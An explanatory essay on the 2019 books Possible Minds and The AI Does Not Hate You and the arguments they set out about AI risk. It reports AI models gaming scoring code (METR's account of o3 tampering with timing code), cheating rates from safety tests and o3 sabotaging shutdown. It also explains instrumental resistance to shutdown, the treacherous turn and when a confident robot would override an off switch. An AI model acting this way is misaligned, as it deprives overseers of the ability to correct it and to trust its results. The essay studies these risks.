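# Possible Minds and The AI Does Not Hate You: two books of 2019 on AI risk for general readers

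## What general readers knew of AI risk before 2019, and how Possible Minds came about

*Possible Minds* and *The AI Does Not Hate You* are two books for readers without technical training about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) and the dangers it may pose to humanity. Penguin Press published *Possible Minds* on 19 February 2019. Its editor, John Brockman, is a New York literary agent who ran Edge, an online salon and foundation for scientists and writers. The book's 25 essays are by scientists, philosophers, entrepreneurs and a few people from the arts. *The AI Does Not Hate You*, by the British science journalist Tom Chivers, came out on 13 June 2019. Chivers reports on the rationalists, a community around the website LessWrong that tries to reason well and worries about advanced AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist with an essay in *Possible Minds*, published his own book,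 *Human Compatible*, that October.

### The ideas both books assume

The AI systems of early 2019 were narrow. A program that translated French could not play chess, and more practice at French would not have taught it to. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. An AGI in an office could draft a contract and then find a fault in the payroll software, learning each job much as a new employee would.

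A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a mind no cleverer than a human's but ten thousand times faster, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

Such a machine would be very good at reaching goals, but choosing the right ones is difficult. The value alignment problem is how to make an AI pursue what people actually want, which is hard to specify. The physicist Max Tegmark imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. If the car takes the order literally, the passenger arrives covered in vomit and chased by police helicopters. The passenger also wanted comfort, safety and a clean record but did not think to mention them, and a system that maximises only speed will sacrifice everything else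 to go even slightly faster.

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other goal. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, illustrated the idea in 2008 with a robot whose only purpose is to win at chess. He argued that unless its designers take special care, a capable enough robot will resist being switched off, even if nobody built in a survival instinct, because it can't win games while it is off. He argued that it will also try to acquire more computing power, because that would help it play better.

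The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. If so, we cannot safely assume that a very intelligent machine would see that chess, or speed, is a silly thing to care about above all else. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips and turns the Earth, including its people, into paperclips and paperclip factories. It understands that its makers would object but has no reason to care.

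The case for alarm depends on three claims together: people fail to specify the right goal, intelligence does not correct the mistake, and pursuing the wrong goal brings the machine into conflict with anyone who might stop it. A critic has to reject at least one of these claims, and the essayists in *Possible Minds* who doubt the danger reject different ones.

### From Wiener to *Life 3.0*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), anticipated much of this. During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns at moving planes. A device that uses its last error to correct its next action works by feedback, as a thermostat does. Wiener developed cybernetics from such cases, as a science of how animals and machines use feedback for control and communication. He explained it to general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950).

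Wiener warned there about machines that make decisions. One that cannot learn will take its instructions literally, and he compared it to the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. A machine that learns is also dangerous, because it changes its own rules of action as it gains experience. Its makers therefore cannot predict its later decisions from its design, and Wiener wrote that nothing obliges it to decide as they would have done. This is recognisably the problem that was named value alignment more than sixty years later.

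In 1950, Wiener feared that a small group of people would use machines to control everyone else. He thought the machines of his day were far too crude to take over by themselves. He also counted armies and corporations as machines, made of flesh and blood. Later writers on AI risk mostly took up what he wrote about learning and left the politics aside.

The idea of runaway AI came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines than people can, that those machines could design still better ones, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. For decades afterwards, most people came across the idea only in films.

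Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) changed that, becoming a bestseller even though it was a dense book from a university press. Bostrom starts from Good's intelligence explosion and considers what would happen if one project got there well ahead of its rivals. The first superintelligence might gain so large an advantage that nobody could restrain it afterwards, and its goals would then determine the future. He argues that those goals could be almost anything (the orthogonality thesis), and that most of them would lead the machine to gather resources and resist correction as instrumental goals. Testing is less reassuring than it seems, because a machine that is still weak has reason to behave well until it is strong, a possibility Bostrom named the "treacherous turn". The argument is weakest in assuming a fast explosion and a single project with a large lead, and critics attacked both assumptions.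 But the book gave people outside the field a specific argument to debate. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

Brockman took up the argument within weeks. Each year Edge put one question to its contributors, and in January 2015 it was "What do you think about machines that think?" The prompt cited Bostrom and Hawking and used the term "existential risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Nearly 200 people answered, and their answers filled 541 pages in book form (Bensinger, 2015). Bensinger's *What to think about machines that think* is a guide to the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. He prepared it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute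 in Berkeley, which works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI and so had a side in the dispute, but the excerpts he chose are mixed.

The AI researcher Joscha Bach came close to the orthogonality thesis. He called intelligence a toolbox that brings no motives with it, and traced the human desires for power and self-preservation to primate evolution. This is less reassuring than it may appear, since Omohundro's chess robot protects itself even though it has no evolved desire to do so. Dirk Helbing, who studies complex social systems, instead expected intelligent machines to learn that cooperation benefits them and to arrive at an ethics better than ours. His argument works best for parties of roughly equal strength, who have something to gain from one another. It is less clear why it should apply to a machine that doesn't need people.

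The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich divided an intelligence explosion into four steps. A system would have to run experiments on the world, discover new structures that simplify its reasoning, design new algorithms and computing mechanisms, and give the resulting systems the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. Dietterich knew of no system that had done all four. He saw danger only in granting autonomy, and thought engineers could prevent it by limiting the resources a new system may use. He set aside the worry that a devious system might persuade people to give it more. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, doubted that faster thinking would help as much as Bostrom supposed. Norvig had spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would not have found one either.

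The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote more bluntly that a program might correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy and still lack the general competence of a person who could do the same. He compared inferring runaway AI from such performances to seeing a better car engine and expecting warp drives. Brooks, Russell, the physicists Seth Lloyd and Neil Gershenfeld, the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn all answered the 2015 question and wrote again for *Possible Minds*.

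Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) reached readers who would not have finished Bostrom's book. Tegmark, an MIT professor, had helped found the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He opens with a story in which a secret team builds an AI called Prometheus, has it earn money from online piecework and then from film and television, and ends up running the world. He later describes a dozen possible aftermaths, some of them pleasant, and asks readers which they would prefer. Tegmark agrees with Bostrom that the danger is a competent AI with the wrong goal, and that it need not be malicious or conscious. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has a goal and is dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

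### What AI could do in February 2019

The renewed interest came from deep learning. A deep learning program consists of many layers of simple numerical units, and training on examples adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the outputs are right. By early 2019 deep learning had made speech recognition and machine translation useful, and Waymo had begun to sell rides in self-driving cars around Phoenix, with a human driver aboard as a backup.

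The most striking results came from games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in full in December 2018, was given only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and learned to beat the strongest existing programs at each by playing against itself. In January 2019 DeepMind showed a system that had defeated two professionals at the video game StarCraft II. None of these systems could do anything outside its games, and opinions varied widely on how long that would last. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford asked leading researchers by what year there would be a 50% chance of AGI. The eighteen who answered gave an average of 2099. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and Brooks said 2200.

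On 14 February 2019, five days before *Possible Minds* appeared, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2. It was a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and writes by doing so repeatedly. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable parameters and was trained on about eight million web pages. Given two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a fluent news report that included an invented scientist and described the unicorns as having four horns. OpenAI noted similar errors, such as fires that burned under water. It also found that the model could answer questions about a passage, summarise and translate a little, though nobody had trained it for those tasks. Citing the risk of misuse, the company at first released only a much smaller version and held back the full model until November.

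GPT-2 was a clumsy step from narrow systems towards general ones, but it was released too late for the essayists to discuss. When they wrote about current AI, they meant programs that sorted images or won games.

### How Brockman made the book

Brockman had been interested in Wiener since the 1960s, when the composer John Cage gave him a copy of *Cybernetics*, Wiener's technical book of 1948. In 2016 he began a series of meetings about AI called "Deep Thinking", with Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* as the common text. Contributors were to read that book and write about AI in response. Penguin said that advances in self-improving machine learning were the reason for returning to Wiener.

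These meetings and dinners included a wider group than the eventual authors. Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference* thanks, among others, Bostrom and the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, neither of whom wrote for the book, as well as the musician Brian Eno and the film director Terry Gilliam.

Readers could respond to Wiener's text in very different ways. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, was another guest without an essay in the book, but he says Brockman's invitation contributed to a manifesto he published separately. In it, he took up Wiener's remarks on corporations and the worship of progress. He also attacked the belief in a coming "Singularity", a point at which AI outruns humanity, as a religion that suits people who have grown rich from computers. He wanted designers to think of people and machines as parts of one system instead of trying to control intelligent machines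 from outside. A reader who started from Wiener's pages on learning machines could end up with views much closer to Bostrom's.

On September 8 and 9, 2018, five months before *Possible Minds* was published, Brockman held a conference at Winvian Farm in Morris, Connecticut. Edge lists fifteen speakers, eleven of whom have essays in the book. The other four were the novelist Ian McEwan, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the philosopher David Chalmers. Brockman treated the event as an update to the book, and Edge released the talks only after the book was out.

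Some of them bear directly on value alignment. Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, considered a superintelligent system that tries to work out what people want by watching what they do. Unless the system allows for the limits of human minds, it may conclude from people's failure to cure cancer that they are not interested in a cure. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate, did not attend but contributed a comment on the debate itself. He was puzzled that people so often declared what AI "cannot do", when the new AI was less than ten years old and such statements went out of date almost immediately. When his teacher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was asked in the 1950s whether computers would ever understand language, he answered "Never", then explained that he meant at least fifty years.

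The Edge Foundation depended for years on money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. In 2019 BuzzFeed News examined the foundation's tax filings and found that it had received almost $857,000 in donations between 2001 and 2017, of which $638,000 came from foundations with ties to Epstein. The last recorded gift was $30,000 in 2015, before the "Deep Thinking" meetings began. In 2026 Jessica Kutz of the news site The 19th reported on emails from 2018 in which Epstein urged Brockman to drop the two women on the guest list for a retreat at a Connecticut farm. Brockman defended the invitations, arguing in part that the women were part of a related book about AI. Kutz names neither the retreat nor the book, and does not report that Epstein paid for either. Neither article contains evidence that the money influenced any of the essays.

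In the finished book, contributors return to Wiener's ideas but also criticize them. Brockman introduces each author with a short note, often an anecdote from his decades among AI researchers. In the opening essay, "Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever", Lloyd argues that Wiener went wrong exactly where he extended cybernetics to human beings. Russell's essay, two chapters later, takes its title, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from a phrase Wiener used in 1960.

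## February 2019: the warnings in Possible Minds

In "The Purpose Put into the Machine", Stuart Russell argues that researchers in his own field, AI, have been working towards the wrong goal. He and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook, which has an estimated five million readers in English. His essay is the most technical of the book's warnings and the only one whose central claim other researchers can check with arithmetic.

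### A machine with a fixed purpose

The US House Oversight Committee released a manuscript of the book in November 2025 under its working title, Brockman's *Deep Thinking*; its wording may differ in places from the printed version. In the manuscript, Russell begins with the standard design for an AI system. Whoever builds or uses the system supplies a rule that scores every outcome, and the system chooses the action with the highest expected score. Researchers work on how to maximise the score and take the rule for granted. Russell had already complained of this in his answer to the 2015 question from Edge, writing that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions".

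He then argues that people cannot write the rule correctly. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and found out too late that this included his food. An AI told to make the oceans less acidic might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere as a side effect. As with Tegmark's car, the system sacrifices whatever the rule leaves out. Today's self-driving cars avoid pedestrians only because engineers built that into the steering, and have no information about what pedestrians prefer.

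A wrong objective would be only a nuisance if people could always stop the machine and correct it. But Russell argues, following Omohundro, that almost any purpose gives a machine a reason to disable its off switch. He therefore warns of a machine that has the wrong purpose and a motive to prevent anyone from changing it.

Russell then answers the usual objections, somewhat impatiently. He tells people who would simply switch the machine off that a superintelligence would have thought of that too, and that they might as well plan to beat AlphaGo by making the right moves. He compares people who say human-level AI is impossible to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the fuel will run out first. He also recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The Rutherford story shows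 that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it gives no reason to think they are wrong about AI.

The most important objection is that a machine clever enough to cause serious trouble would also understand that it was doing so. Russell, who cites Rodney Brooks for a version of this objection, replies that nobody can tell from a chessboard that the aim is checkmate, since the same pieces are used in suicide chess, where players try to lose them. His reply applies the orthogonality thesis to a machine that understands human wishes.

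### What AI systems have done with imperfect objectives

In 2019 this was mostly a theoretical argument. Since then, researchers have observed AI systems pursuing a measure of success at the expense of what people wanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published by the evaluator METR in June 2025, describes such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model. METR gave o3 a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, and in about 30% of 128 runs o3 raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. When asked to make a piece of code run faster, for example, it tampered with the code that measured the speed. On a larger set of software tasks the rate was 0.7%. METR noted that o3 could read the full scoring code in the first set but not in the second, though the tasks also differed in other ways. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether its conduct had matched the user's intentions, it answered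 no ten times out of ten, which suggests that understanding what people want may not be enough to prevent the problem.

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan put AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which they cheated on the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. The newest systems still cheat, then, but their rates differ widely on the same tests, even between two models from one company. Russell's premise holds as a description of a common fault, but the figures do not support the stronger reading that any capable system must have the fault to a serious degree.

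The evidence on off switches is thinner. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. One model, o3, sabotaged the shutdown in 7 runs out of 100, although it had been instructed to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in their own tests once they stated plainly in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the problems. This suggests that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The result does not rule out Omohundro's explanation, because a system bent on finishing its task would also behave like this, but it makes confusion, the simpler explanation, more likely.

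None of this shows that AI will take over. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace divides the case for catastrophe into steps. The first is that superhuman systems are likely to be "goal-directed", meaning roughly that they steer the world towards particular outcomes. A model that tampers with a timer has found a shortcut in one task, but it may not have any aim that outlasts the task. The experiment also does not test whether the model would seek power or could keep it against human opposition. But low rates of cheating are only limited comfort, because if Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is possible, a system that knew it was being watched would also rarely cheat.

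### Russell's remedy

Russell proposes to give the machine a different kind of purpose, a problem defined so that people would be happy with the result however well the machine solved it. Having a person reward the machine at intervals for good behaviour is an obvious candidate, but it fails badly if the machine's objective is to collect as much reward as possible, because the best solution is then to seize control of the person and force the rewards out of them.

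In Russell's own version, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences about the future, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human choices. He gives the example of Harriet, who likes staples slightly more than paper clips, and Robby, a robot that makes them for her without knowing her tastes. Harriet first makes two items as a demonstration, and then Robby can make ninety of one kind or fifty of each. If she makes two staples, Robby will reasonably conclude that she cares mainly about staples and make ninety, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, he will make fifty of each, worth 50. So if Harriet knows Robby is watching, she does better by teaching him than by making what she likes best.

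The same uncertainty changes how the machine treats its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the action is.

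Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A well-informed human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working. The table varies the robot's confidence, and its last row assumes the human sometimes makes mistakes.

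| The robot's belief about the action | Act at once | Switch off | Let the human decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Certain of +10, human never errs | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Certain of +10, human wrongly stops it 10% of the time | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The general formula for the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

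where U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value, and E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting and the second is the value of the better alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision is free information, and free information cannot make a sensible decision-maker worse off.

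In the last row of the table, the robot is certain of +10, so it learns nothing from a human who presses the switch. Waiting lowers its average score by one point, so it does better by going ahead. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. More generally, the paper proves that a robot that is sure what the human wants has no reason to override a perfectly rational human, but does have one as soon as the human might make a mistake.

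Russell writes that his machine will "never achieve complete certainty" about human preferences, but this does not guarantee that it will keep deferring, because a robot can stop well before it is certain. Suppose the payoffs are the same, and the human stops every bad action but also one good action in ten. If p is the robot's probability that the action is good, waiting is worth 9p and acting is worth 30p − 20, so acting is worth more once p passes 20/21, or about 95%. A machine that has learned a great deal about people, including how often they make mistakes, could pass that point on many decisions. It would be right to act without waiting if its beliefs were accurate, but if it were confident and wrong, it would do so when people needed the switch.

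The mathematics doesn't address a second difficulty. The game assumes a robot that already wants what is best for the human. Engineers would still have to build one, and training a system to score well on tests doesn't guarantee that they have. Russell still supports the proposal. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he predicts that fixed objectives will become steadily less workable as AI moves into ordinary life, and again recommends uncertainty about the objective instead.

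### Models of people

The remedy's success depends on how well a machine understands the people it learns from. Russell concedes in Brockman's manuscript that people are irrational and weak-willed, and that their actions often misrepresent what they want. A losing chess player, for example, makes moves that lead to defeat but usually wanted to win. People's preferences also conflict, so a machine serving many of them has to weigh one person against another, a problem philosophers have not solved. Some people enjoy the suffering of others, and Russell suggests giving such preferences no weight. That is sensible, but it requires someone to make a moral judgement that the machine did not learn from behaviour.

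Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-author of the off-switch paper, is one of two other contributors to the book who work on this part of the problem. In the summary that Brockman (2019) printed in *Possible Minds*, she holds that people "will have to formally enter the AI problem definition somewhere". She had explained in a passage that Clark quotes in *The Future of AI Needs To Have More People in It* (2017) that self-driving cars otherwise treat pedestrians and other drivers like rolling balls and plastic bags, as moving obstacles to avoid.

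The off-switch game shows why this matters for safety as well as for driving. If the robot models the human as a random event, like lightning striking the switch, it learns nothing about the action from a press. With the first set of numbers above, if the human presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth half of −2, or −1, so the robot would do better to turn itself off. If the action were good, it would do better to disable the switch. The robot gains by waiting only if it believes people have reasons for pressing the switch.

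Tom Griffiths, the Princeton cognitive scientist, argues that a system needs good "generative models" of human behaviour before it can infer what people want. Such a model reproduces how a person's goals and beliefs lead to actions, so that a machine can work backwards from the action to the goal. At Edge's conference on the book's themes, Griffiths said that a superintelligence would have to simulate a mind with much less computing power than its own, which was the point of his example about people who fail to cure cancer. The same ability would help a robot in the last row of the table, which has to judge whether someone pressing the switch has spotted a danger or made a slip. But a better model of human error also gives the machine more opportunities to conclude that the human is mistaken.

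### Tegmark and Tallinn on the stakes

Russell is mainly concerned with how to build the machine, while Max Tegmark asks in "Let's Aspire to More Than Making Ourselves Obsolete" why people are building it with so little thought about what comes after. He starts with the economic incentive. Each time a machine does a job more cheaply, its owners profit and customers pay less, and this incentive does not weaken as the remaining jobs run out. Affordable AGI could by definition do every job more cheaply than a person, so Tegmark argues that anyone who says people will always find new well-paid work is in effect predicting that AI research will fail. He adds that people are also driven to build AGI by curiosity and the hope of longer lives.

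Tegmark thinks people say little about the outcome partly because their salaries depend on not seeing it and partly because the threat is hard to picture. Someone who warned of a nuclear arms race in 1930 would have had no film of an explosion to show. He cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which AI experts thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2040–50, but his argument depends little on the date.

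Tegmark makes two recommendations. The first is to study in advance what could go wrong, as NASA did before it put astronauts on a rocket. That was safety engineering, and nobody called it scaremongering. The comparison is fair as a defence of the motive, but NASA's engineers had a rocket to examine, while in 2019 nobody knew what an AGI would look like. The second is to agree on a future worth having and steer towards it. He points to the Asilomar principles of 2017, 23 guidelines for AI that call, among other things, for shared prosperity and for avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons.

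Tegmark also sees a danger in successfully making a superintelligence obey its owner. It would carry out whatever the owner wanted, and he compares it to Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised deportations to the death camps. His point is a useful correction to any account of alignment that stops at obedience. He is less careful when he argues that a superintelligence is "by definition" better at achieving its goals than people are and "will therefore prevail". The outcome of a conflict also depends on each side's resources and on whether other AI systems are helping the people.

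Jaan Tallinn's "Dissident Messages" gives the strongest warning, that continued progress in AI can start "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone" unless people make a great effort to prevent it. Tallinn took the idea from the blog of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, whom he met in California in 2009. His Skype colleagues were not persuaded. He compares the warning to one he heard as a boy in Soviet Estonia, that the occupation was illegitimate and must end. Dissidents suffered for saying so, respectable people later repeated it in a weaker form, and the plain version eventually prevailed. Tallinn reckoned that the AI warning had reached the stage the Estonian one was at in 1988.

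The comparison explains Tallinn's tone better than it supports his conclusion, since plenty of ignored warnings have been false. One of his better arguments concerns evolution, which produced human brains without foresight, and in far less time than it had needed to get single cells to live together. Engineers work faster, and the width of the birth canal does not limit the size of their machines. Humans then escaped the process that made them, and their decisions now shape the planet more than natural selection does. Tallinn expects a machine that plans better than humans to escape their control in the same way. But evolution involved no attempt to keep control, whereas engineers can test a system and withdraw it, at least until it can resist. The analogy therefore shows that makers can lose control, but not how likely that is.

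Tallinn also explains how a machine could kill everyone without hating them. People need oxygen and a narrow range of temperature and pressure to survive. Computers don't, and a superintelligence might prefer a much colder Earth, where it could compute more efficiently. He therefore calls AI an environmental risk, and finds debates about jobs and biased algorithms "stunningly parochial".

Tallinn's argument for acting at once is weaker. He cites a survey in which 40% of AI researchers considered the risks of advanced AI an important problem, and asks readers to imagine a plane about to take off when 40% of experts believe there is a bomb on board. But the survey, which Grace and others published in 2017, had asked only whether an argument of Russell's pointed to an important problem, which is a much less alarming claim. When it asked how likely advanced machine intelligence was to have an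 extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, the median answer was 5%. A 5% chance of a bomb would still keep most people off a plane, so Tallinn could have made his point with the lower figure.

All three have campaigned since. Russell called for safe AI development in the BBC's Reith Lectures, as Prospect (2021) reported. Tallinn raised the idea of regulating computing power in Palladium's *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'* (2019). By signing the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, all three asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

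### Hillis on the superintelligences already here

In his essay for the book, *The First Machine Intelligences*, the computer designer W. Daniel Hillis takes up Wiener's remark about machines of flesh and blood. He argues that nation states and corporations are already superintelligences, made of people and information technology. In his view, they know more than any individual and can make more complicated plans. They also have goals that nobody chose for them, which can diverge from the interests of citizens or shareholders. Hillis insists that phrases such as "what China wants" are literal, because the goals direct what the organisation does.

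Hillis explained the mechanism in his talk *Emergences* (2019). Employees could once ignore a foolish or unkind company policy. Now the policy is in the software, and they often cannot help a customer even if they want to. Hillis says nobody at Facebook decided to promote conspiracy groups; they grew out of its business model. Russell also used social media as an example at a seminar on the book, recorded in Long Now's *The purpose that we put into the machine*, where he discussed filter bubbles and warned that with the wrong purpose "we're toast". Companies also use their wealth to influence the governments that are supposed to restrain them, and so become wealthier. Hillis therefore suggests that anyone who wants to control superintelligence should practise on corporations first.

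Hillis may be too pessimistic about how hard it is to control corporations. He cites W. Ross Ashby's cybernetic law that a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls, and concludes that no individual can control a large organisation. Yet a court can dissolve a company without understanding everything it does. Corporations also depend on employees, who can refuse to work and who need the same air as everyone else. Tallinn, too, describes big corporations as nonhuman machines with interests of their own, but he fears AI more because it would not depend on people in this way.

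The psychologist Alison Gopnik, another contributor to the book, raised a different objection after the talk. She said that if states and corporations are superintelligences, people have lived with them since industrialisation and have on average become healthier and safer. She saw no principle that made a conflict of goals inevitable. Hillis replied that the issue was the balance of power, and that technology had lately done more to help large corporations coordinate and gather resources than to help individuals influence those corporations.

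## February 2019: the doubts in Possible Minds, and how the book was received

Gopnik's point that people have grown healthier and safer is close to the argument of her fellow psychologist Steven Pinker, of Harvard. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he contends that people who foresee disaster from AI overlook the laws, norms and institutions that keep technology in check. Pinker sees a tension between two themes in Wiener. Wiener defended the open society, which corrects its mistakes through feedback, but he also dreaded machines that nobody could correct. Pinker thinks the first theme gives good reason to doubt the second.

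Pinker's evidence is the history of safety. Death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century, largely because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. This impressive record shows that feedback works for accidents that happen often and leave survivors who can study them, but the people he is answering fear an accident that would leave nobody able to correct it.

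### Pinker's case against alarm

Pinker begins by separating intelligence from motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans, intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources because both evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Machines did not evolve this way, so a more intelligent machine need not want to rule anyone.

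Pinker later acknowledged that this is the orthogonality thesis, though he thought the term was a fancy name for a distinction David Hume had made. It is a good answer to films about robot uprisings, but it does not answer Omohundro's example of a chess robot that resists being switched off even though power is not one of its goals.

Pinker took up that point in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits...* (2020), a podcast debate. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution shaped it to protect the colony rather than itself. The examples show that a complex system need not preserve itself. But the phone makes no plans, and the bee fits Omohundro's account rather well, since it gives up its life when that serves its goal. A machine like the bee would still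 resist a shutdown that interfered with its goal.

Pinker also objects to the picture of intelligence as a substance that can solve any problem if there is enough of it. He calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of a particular domain, and he doubts that AGI is a coherent idea. In his view, knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, so it can grow only as fast as the tests can be done. In a later podcast, Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker gave the example of clinical trials, which take the same time however fast the researcher thinks.

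That is a strong argument against an AI that becomes all-powerful overnight, but Russell's warning rests on a much weaker claim. In the 2020 debate Russell agreed that intelligence has no single scale, and mentioned that chimpanzees beat people at remembering long strings of digits. Chimpanzees still have little chance against humans. He expected machines to become more general gradually. In Go, for example, the whole board is visible, the rules are known and a player has a couple of hundred legal moves. Researchers try to relax restrictions like these without making the decisions worse, and a military general or a chief executive facing the resulting system might feel as helpless as Go champions do now.

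Pinker adds that an AI that did want power would be "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people built its processors, supplied its energy and connected it to machinery. He advises against building an unstoppable doomsday computer. But people may provide the processors, energy and connections for ordinary commercial reasons. Russell pointed to the software that selects posts on social media, which is very simple and contains no concept of a human being, yet determines what billions of people read every day without having gained that influence by force.

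### Brilliant and stupid at once

Pinker is most scornful of the value alignment problem. He lists the usual scenarios: an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and another, trained to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces, tiles the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He calls these stories self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can work out how to rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. For Pinker, intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends.

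Pinker separates intelligence from goals when he dismisses the will to power, but he overlooks that separation when he dismisses the paperclips. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, a machine can understand what people meant and still pursue something else, just as a con man understands what his victims want. A small example is o3, which cheated in METR's tests and then agreed that users would not have wanted it to.

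In the debate he argued more from engineering. Even a car, he said, isn't designed only to get from A to B as fast as possible, since it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell replied that the number of goals doesn't matter, because any list of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and the danger comes from whatever the ranking leaves out.

To see why, suppose a machine has 100 units of some resource to divide among ten things that people care about, and its designers have remembered only nine of them. Any unit spent on the tenth could have raised the machine's score on the other nine, so the tenth gets nothing, however carefully the designers weighted the rest. Russell's own example of a forgotten item was the colour of the sky. Nobody lists it among human values because nobody is proposing to make the sky orange with pink stripes, but plenty of people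 would be upset if a machine did.

Pinker proposed testing any system thoroughly before giving it control of anything. Russell thought this optimistic, because Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault in its arithmetic, and a test of a powerful AI would have to cover its effects on the world as well as its calculations. He also described an exchange with Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, who told him that only an extremely stupid person would put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximising clicks, LeCun said Facebook had given that up years ago because it was the wrong objective.

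Both men made concessions. Pinker said he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". Russell did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or restrict further development. They disagreed mainly about whether raising the alarm is useful. Russell argued that the safety culture Pinker admires consists largely of engineers pointing out how a design could fail. Pinker replied that alarm also does harm. He said that exaggerated fear of nuclear power has kept countries burning fossil fuels, and that work on AI scenarios takes clever people's time away from climate change and pandemics.

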